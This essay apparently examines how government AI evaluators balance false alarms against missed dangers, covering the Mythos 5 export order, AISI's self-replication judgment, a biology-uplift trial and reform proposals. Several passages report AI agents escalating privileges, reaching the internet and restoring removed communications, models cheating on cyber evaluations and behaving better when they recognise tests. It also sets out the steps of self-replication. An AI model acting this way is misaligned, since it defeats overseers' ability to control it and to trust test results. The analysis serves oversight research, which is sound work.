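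According to the Center for AI Safety, the break-ins prompted Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to introduce a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. In response to the break-ins, many members of Congress also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of three companies to pause AI development. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that one real incident persuades politicians more than a year of test results.

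AISI's figures may have had some influence in Washington. In the summer AISI found that the best openly downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In August the White House was reportedly planning to extend its voluntary testing framework to open models once they became capable enough. The Center for AI Safety links the plan to the shrinking gap, but doesn't show that officials acted because of AISI's work.

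### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models went offline. The government's own testers seem to have had little to do with the decision. The government later reversed it.

The department cited national security, but senators were still asking for an unclassified explanation in August, so the public can't compare the evidence with the decision. Transformer, relying partly on Politico's reporting, names seven officials who took part in the discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos: the national cyber director, the treasury and commerce secretaries, the commerce official for industry and security, and three White House aides. Chris Fall, the head of the testing centre, was not among them. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following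 Monday.

Pressure to restore access also came from politicians and their staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic. A White House economic adviser pressed for terms friendlier to the industry. In Transformer's account, the centre's test results explain neither the ban nor the effort to end it.

The government's reversal does not prove that the order was a false alarm, because officials may lift a justified ban that is unpopular or expensive. If they would lift 90% of needless bans and 60% of justified ones, someone who gave this ban a 50% chance of being needless should raise that only to 60% after the reversal. Officials may also have lifted it because Anthropic agreed to new precautions, in which case the danger could have been real in June and smaller afterwards.

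AISI's test incident suggests that Mythos 5 warranted some concern. It doesn't vindicate the order, because a ban on foreign customers would not have stopped the break-ins by models that American companies were testing internally.

The administration's feud with Anthropic is another possible explanation for the order. But the government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, which is weak evidence that it was not only punishing Anthropic. Without knowing the grounds for the order, nobody outside the government can say whether it was a false alarm.

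Even so, a minister or company that remembers the reversal may take the centre's next warning about a model less seriously, whether or not the centre recommended the ban. When leaders ignore an evaluator's findings, the evaluator can still lose credibility for the leaders' mistakes, and it gets no chance to earn credibility by being right.

### A reassurance about self-replication

Official assessors also make reassuring judgments, which can turn out to be wrong. In December 2025, AISI judged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems.

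To replicate itself, a model would need to copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to another computer and run the copy there. To survive for long, it would also need to obtain computing power and avoid being noticed. A model might manage some of these steps in a test but fail to complete all of them against real companies' security.

Two months later Bengio and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about a broader danger, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it predates both Mythos models.

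The July break-ins brought models closer to some parts of self-replication. OpenAI's agents gained administrator privileges, reached the internet and restored communications that the company had removed. In AISI's incident, agents left instructions that later agents used. But neither these accounts nor the summaries of AISI's posts up to 26 October 2026 describe a model copying its own weights to an outside computer and running there.

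So nothing in the public record contradicts AISI's judgment. This supports the judgment only modestly, because a developer might not notice that a model had copied itself, or might not announce it. The judgment also concerned the models of 2025. If a model released in late 2026 replicated itself, that would not make AISI wrong about the earlier models, but anyone still relying on its reassurance would have been misled.

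### Biological misuse and the trial by Hong and colleagues

Companies and governments have also warned that AI could help beginners make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. The concern was hard to check because most tests measured a model's knowledge rather than what a person could do in a laboratory with its help.

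Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

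Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI gave no visible advantage on the main measure, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

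Even a weak trial should change a careful official's mind somewhat. If the official had thought AI help was equally likely to double the odds of success or make no difference, then applying Bayes's rule to the number who succeeded in each group would lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to roughly 30%.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

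Biology experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. At the predicted rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. This is a rare case of expert predictions about a danger from AI being checked against a result, and the predictions were too high.

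Fear of blame is not needed to explain the forecasters' error. They were not officials answering for a threat assessment, and they also overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. Jeffrey Friedman's survey found a similar tendency to judge statements true among officials who risked nothing by being wrong.

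The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions, and many struggled to get accurate answers from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

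*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The gain was large on almost every set of questions, but not on one that asked for long answers about virology. An evaluator who had only these scores would expect AI to help much more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

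The trial therefore counts against the claim that mid-2025 models gave beginners dramatic help with laboratory work. It doesn't refute the developers' more cautious statement that they could not rule out meaningful help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial ended in August 2025, more than seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Safety has since noted a report that AI designed complete genomes for 16 new viruses, but that doesn't show that a beginner could make them.

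AISI's latest posts on biology, from 26 October 2026, are about safeguards. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly downloadable protein models worked, but that users might be able to undo the protection with further training. It also tested whether AI agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, because restricting access to a tool achieves less if an agent can recreate it. Neither study estimates how likely an attack is.

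### Why these judgments are hard to score

Anyone can check a tornado warning the next day, but none of the judgments about AI came with a deadline, and several did not specify an event that would prove them wrong.

| Judgment | What would count against it | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems | Repeated failure against real systems of this kind | AISI tested it on simulated networks |
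| Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 threatened national security | Evidence that foreign users could do no serious harm with them | The government has not explained its grounds in detail |
| Models are unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions | Confirmed cases of replication | "Unlikely" allows for some cases, and a copy might go unnoticed |
| Models might meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons | Large trials that find no useful help | Researchers disagree about how much help is meaningful |

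The wording protects the assessor in some of these cases. A developer that says it can't rule out a danger will hardly ever be wrong, because it hasn't said how likely the danger is. If it had stated a 10% chance, critics could compare many such estimates with what happened. But the developer may avoid a number for an honest reason, since nobody has a record of similar cases to calculate one from.

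Warnings are even harder to score when they prompt precautions. Developers who add filters after a worrying test reduce the chance of an attack, so a year without one is poor evidence that the test was misleading. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by switching the filters off and measuring how much help the models could give, rather than the harm that followed. Researchers can test laboratory skills this way, but they can't run a model against a country's power stations to see what it would do.

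The models that assessors judge also keep changing. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview could not finish the industrial simulation, but in May a newer version of the same model finished it. Both versions had the same name, so a critic who ignored the version could wrongly accuse AISI of an error. AISI also found that raising the limits on computing changed how capable models appeared and how fast they seemed to improve. A fair score would therefore have to apply to a particular version under stated conditions.

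Models can also distort test results. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may look more skilled than it is, which could lead an honest evaluator to overestimate the threat. A model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual could lead the evaluator to underestimate it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and no safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. But if half of the dangerous models that the test would have flagged recognise it and behave well, the test catches only 45%, and a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. An evaluator with a warning threshold of 5% should warn only in the second case, although the model passed in both. Evaluators who don't know how often models recognise their tests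 can't tell which case they are in.

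## Ways to make assessors less afraid of either error

Reformers have proposed several ways to make official assessors less afraid of being wrong. Some proposals would change how superiors judge an assessor's work, and others would make an honest mistake harder to punish. Betts doubted that any procedure could remove the pressure from both sides, and each remedy has its own problems.

### Scoring probability forecasts

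When superiors judge an assessor by one notorious case, every assessor has a reason to fear such cases. Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence agencies to judge analysts on large numbers of forecasts instead. Analysts would give a probability for each forecast, and the agency would later compare it with what happened. Each question would have to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. An agency would therefore ask "Will Iran test a nuclear device before 1 January 2028?" rather than "Will Iran become more aggressive?"

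Analysts who report probabilities let the people who use their forecasts decide what probability justifies a warning, so the analysts' scores depend on how well they read the evidence. A long record also exposes exaggeration. If an analyst who is afraid of missing a threat reports 56% whenever the true probability is 20%, 24 such forecasts imply about 13 events, but only about five happen. Smaller exaggerations take much longer to detect. If the analyst reports 25% instead, a reviewer needs about 250 forecasts before the gap reaches twice its standard error.

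After a disaster, a director with a good forecasting record can show that events the agency called 10% likely have happened about 10% of the time. The agency can also test its methods. Managers at American intelligence agencies rate how rigorously their analysts think, but Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that the agencies had not checked whether the analysts with the best ratings were the most accurate. There was also no evidence that "structured analytical techniques", the exercises all trainees learn to guard against bias, worked as intended.

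People who are judged by a score will try to improve it, sometimes without forecasting any better. In their chapter on accountability, Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Intelligence managers could similarly improve their analysts' scores by adding easy questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix on a summer day. An analyst with an average squared error of 0.20 on 50 hard questions could halve it by also answering 50 nearly certain ones. Someone other than the analyst's managers should therefore choose the questions.

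Squared-error scoring also gives analysts little reason to take rare dangers seriously. An analyst who reports 0% for every danger with a true probability of 1% raises their average penalty per forecast by only 0.0001. If one of those dangers could kill thousands of people, the public would object to the error much more strongly than such a small penalty reflects.

A wrong forecast can also make itself come true. In an example from Tetlock and Mellers, officials wrongly treat a population as pro-Taliban, and their harsh operations then drive it to support the Taliban. The forecast would score well even though it caused the problem.

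The first agency to adopt scoring would take a risk, because critics could use its published mistakes against it and prediction markets might prove more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that a prudent director might refuse for these reasons. They also consider a bleaker possibility, that politicians find intelligence useful when they are in power and enjoy attacking it when they are not, in which case they would not want a fair record.

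### Agreeing in advance on acceptable errors

Even an assessor who reports probabilities has to decide which dangers are likely enough to mention. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers should tell analysts how to weigh false alarms against misses. For a rare catastrophe, a manager might accept dozens of false alarms to avoid one miss, but for more common events the manager might weigh the two errors equally. An assessor who followed that instruction would have a defence after either error.

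In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a leader who counted a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm would accept about 215 false alarms and 11 misses. The agency could write down those figures at the start of the year. A later inquiry could then ask whether the agency had done much worse than expected, which is fairer than asking why it missed one particular danger.

Few politicians want to sign such a document. Tetlock and Mellers propose a compromise in which the agency scores its forecasts neutrally but also shows its overseers how those forecasts would score under different weightings of the two errors. Politicians could argue in public about which weighting was right, but they could not press analysts for a higher or lower estimate. On the most contentious subjects, each side might hold back for fear that the other would criticize its choice of weighting.

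Superiors should not simply multiply the penalty for one error, because analysts would then skew the probabilities they report, as the earlier formula shows. Superiors could avoid this by basing the penalty on the decision each report leads to. Suppose a leader promises to act on any probability above 5%. An analyst would lose 1 point for a report above 5% if there is no danger, and 19 points for a report below 5% if there is danger.

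| True probability | Average cost of reporting above 5% | Average cost of reporting below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.90 |

In both rows, the honest report receives the smaller penalty. But this score would be the same for 6% and 90%, so the agency would have to use it alongside the ordinary score.

The agreement protects assessors only if leaders keep to it when that is hardest. After an attack that killed hundreds of people, a president would have to remind the public that the government had knowingly accepted some risk of missing an attack. A leader could disown the agreement if it were secret, and opponents would quote from it if it were published.

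### Judging the reasoning or the result

Superiors can judge assessors by how they reached a conclusion (process accountability) or by whether it was right (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers thought American agencies emphasised process. A 2007 directive required analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also called for accurate judgments, but allowed for missing information.

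Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to punish people for bad luck. They warn that analysts who must answer for outcomes will stay close to one another's forecasts, or insist that a failed forecast was right except for its timing. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that process rules can become rituals that managers use to deflect critics, and that a record of results can vindicate a dissenter whom colleagues have dismissed as sloppy.

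Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two systems in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could each answer up to 137 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015. Nearly all the volunteers had a university degree, and all took the same 90-minute forecasting course.

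Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to one of three systems. The outcome group was judged only on accuracy. The process group was judged on the quality of its reasoning, and the researchers promised that bad luck would not hurt its scores. A hybrid group was judged equally on both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. Trained forecasters determined the other half by rating the written explanations without knowing who wrote them.

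The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and measured the error of that average on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5 on this scale.

| What the group answered for | Average error | Equivalent probability given to the correct answer on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
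| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. The difference between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller, and on a second measure of error it was too small to rule out chance. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. People with no accountability had an average error of 0.41, while a separate group held accountable for outcomes had 0.28. This result is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random and thought the two groups were poorly matched.

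The one clear advantage of process accountability was that it produced more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group had written the explanation. The hybrid system looks attractive for an intelligence agency, which has to persuade its consumers as well as be right, because it gave up little accuracy and kept most of the persuasiveness.

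The volunteers had no careers at stake, and they soon learned whether they had been right. Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, and better guidelines might have improved its results. The process groups kept about 80% of their members, compared with about 85% for the outcome groups, which could have affected the comparison.

The tournament also held people accountable for outcomes in a very different way from an inquiry after a disaster. Chang and colleagues scored people on many questions and penalised both kinds of error equally. An inquiry examines one outcome, usually a miss, and ignores the harmless cases that the agency judged correctly. The tournament is therefore good evidence for scoring assessors' judgements, but it does not support firing people after a scandal.

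### Corrections that create the opposite bias

Agencies often respond to errors by warning all their analysts against a particular bias. A general warning against overconfidence may make everyone hedge, including analysts who were already too cautious. The Canadian intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident, so such a warning could have made them worse. Suppose events that an analyst calls 80% likely happen 90% of the time. If the warning leads the analyst to say 70% instead, the error doubles from 10 percentage points to 20.

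Warnings about confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, may similarly make analysts doubt every conclusion until they can no longer reach one. The beta-shift cycle has the same fault, because an agency that has just missed a danger tells its analysts to lean toward alarm without knowing how far they should go.

An agency needs a scored record to know which way its analysts err and by how much. It can then adjust their figures without trying to change how they work. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the Canadian probabilities closer to 0% and 100% brought them nearer to the actual outcomes. But an adjustment based on past errors will mislead if the analysts change their habits, which they may do after a scandal or once they learn that the agency is adjusting their figures.

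### Protecting assessors from punishment

A fixed term would let leaders choose an assessor but not remove that person for one unwelcome finding. Tetlock and Mellers compare the independence of intelligence agencies with that of the Federal Reserve, and cite evidence that more independent central banks better manage the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But they think analysts with the job security of tenured professors might ignore policymakers' needs and write only for each other.

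A fixed term doesn't protect an agency's budget or its access to leaders. A director who hopes for a second term also has more reason to please those leaders as the first ends. A single non-renewable term would avoid this, as would Butler's suggestion of appointing a chairman who is in their last job. Junior analysts would still depend on their managers for promotion.

A duty to publish on a fixed timetable would stop officials from releasing only the findings they liked. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) offers a comparison with car safety, where American government researchers crash cars with dummies inside and publish the results. But a published finding gives critics more to attack, so an intelligence analyst who has to publish may write vaguely. Crash testers have less room to be vague because they report measurements.

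A no-fault inquiry investigates why an error happened without assigning personal blame, so witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes. Congress took a small step toward this when it protected service members who testified about Pearl Harbor, though nobody knows how much more they revealed as a result.

Such an inquiry also affects the warning threshold. Suppose an assessor cares about the public, for whom a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19, but also expects a personal penalty equal to 10 units for either error.

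| Personal penalties | Total cost of a false alarm | Total cost of a miss | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| For both errors | 11 | 29 | 28% |
| For both errors, but halved | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| For neither error | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| For false alarms only | 11 | 19 | 37% |

Reducing the penalties for both misses and false alarms moves the assessor toward the public's threshold of 5%, but forgiving only misses makes this assessor even less willing to warn. Governments mostly hold formal inquiries after misses, while an assessor who raises a false alarm may lose influence without any inquiry. A no-fault rule that covers only formal inquiries could therefore discourage assessors from warning.

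No-fault inquiries can also protect careless people. An inquiry could make exceptions for concealment and gross neglect, but it would then have to decide who was guilty of them, and witnesses would again have a reason to keep quiet. Leaders may also dismiss people to restore public confidence, whatever an inquiry finds.

### Dissenters and agreed tests

An agency can protect disagreement by making it someone's job. But Betts argued that leaders may ignore a dissenter who has to object to everything. Leaders may also choose dissenters who will push the assessment the way they want, as with Team B.

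Tetlock and Mellers prefer adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed to settle scientific disputes. People who really disagree decide in advance what evidence would make each side less confident. Because the critics believe their own case, leaders can't dismiss it as an exercise. The critics also earn credibility if their forecasts prove better than the agency's.

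Their example is a dispute about China. One side thinks China wants to expand, and the other thinks its aims are defensive but that American pressure could make it aggressive. If the Chinese navy claims islands more aggressively than the second side expected, that side might have to lower its confidence from 90% to 75%. This reduces the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, which is the right change if such behaviour is three times as likely under the rival theory.

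But the two theories may make the same predictions for years, and both sides can usually find an excuse for a surprise. Tetlock and Mellers admit that such collaborations are difficult even among psychologists, and that nobody knows how well the method would work in politics. An agency that invited its critics to take part would also risk losing to them.

### What suits an AI evaluator

Government AI evaluators have few disasters to learn from, but they could forecast smaller events. For example, AISI could state the probability that an openly downloadable model will complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network by a certain date. It could also forecast the results of laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues. If an evaluator made 20 forecasts a year, all at the same stated probability, it would take more than 12 years to show that it was saying 25% when the true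 chance was 20%, though a large exaggeration would show much sooner.

Success with these questions may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Tetlock and Mellers expect the best methods for predicting common, short-term events to differ from the best methods for predicting rare, long-term ones. An evaluator with an excellent record of predicting test scores a year ahead could still be badly wrong about the chance of a model escaping human control.

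AI evaluators also rarely get the quick, clear feedback that the tournament forecasters had, so their superiors should probably give more weight to process. The superiors could check whether an evaluator specified its tests in advance, recorded the exact model version, let another body repeat the work and examined each result closely. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, warned that a test of whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake made along the way. Evaluators have to read the whole record of what the agent did.

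Forecasts can be scored even if they are secret. An inspector with the right clearance could hold an evaluator's sealed forecasts, score them later and publish only the totals. Outsiders would learn whether dangers that the evaluator called 10% likely came true about 10% of the time, without learning how to carry out an attack. The inspector would have to be independent of both the evaluator and the White House, or nobody would trust the totals.

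More reports of real incidents would also give evaluators more outcomes to check their forecasts against. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by the business group Leadership Now Project that includes mandatory incident reporting, liability rules for AI companies and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Liability may weaken reporting, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to define an incident narrowly. A no-fault rule for prompt reports would reduce that fear, but victims might object if it also prevented them from suing.

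### A law for the American centre

In June, a committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write the American centre's role into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer argues that a legal basis would help protect the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Greater stability might also help it recruit.

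Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the law would let the centre do something like its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Officials could still ignore its findings. To reduce the director's fear of either error, Congress would also have to limit the grounds for removing the director and require the centre to publish on a timetable. Even then, Congress could cut the centre's budget if it disliked the findings.

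The bill calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, perhaps to the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But moving the centre to a security department could make it easier to classify its findings.

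A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Transformer reports that the provision on state laws went too far for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

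Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is revising another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties in safety rules for advanced models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because a Republican is still president.

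### Releasing the testing framework

CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, finalised in August. While the framework is secret, the public can't tell whether it specifies which test results should delay a model's release, or who makes that decision.

A published framework could protect evaluators much as advance agreement on errors would protect intelligence analysts. If the framework called for a delay after a certain result, a director who reported that result would be following an instruction rather than starting a dispute with a developer. Outsiders could also check whether officials had followed their own rules, which they could not do when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

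Publishing too much detail could help developers train models to pass the tests, or show attackers which abilities to look for. The White House could reduce both risks by publishing the consequences of each result but keeping the test questions secret. A more basic objection is that the framework is voluntary, so publishing it would not oblige companies to submit models or officials to act on the testers' findings.

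### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Some reformers want to place outside evaluators inside AI companies to examine models during training and read records of what AI agents do. Testing a finished model shortly before release might not have revealed the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged before the July break-ins.

A company could still end the arrangement if it disliked a warning. In the earlier example, an evaluator who was certain to lose access worth 19 points for warning would never warn. If a fixed contract reduced the chance of that loss to 10%, the expected loss would fall to 1.9 points and the warning threshold to about 15%. That is still three times the public's 5% threshold, and the chance of losing access would rise again when the contract came up for renewal.

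Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day could also become yes-men, because they would learn what its managers hope to hear. They would know the models better than a distant government office could, but they might come to share the company's assumptions about which risks matter.

The Great American AI Act would have the American centre license and supervise private auditors. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice, according to Transformer. Needing a licence would give auditors a reason to satisfy the government as well as the company. But if developers could choose among licensed auditors, they could still favour the most lenient.

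The centre could remove that choice by assigning auditors itself and rotating them between companies. It would then have to find people who understood the most advanced models but did not depend on the developers for their next job, which would be hard on its small budget.
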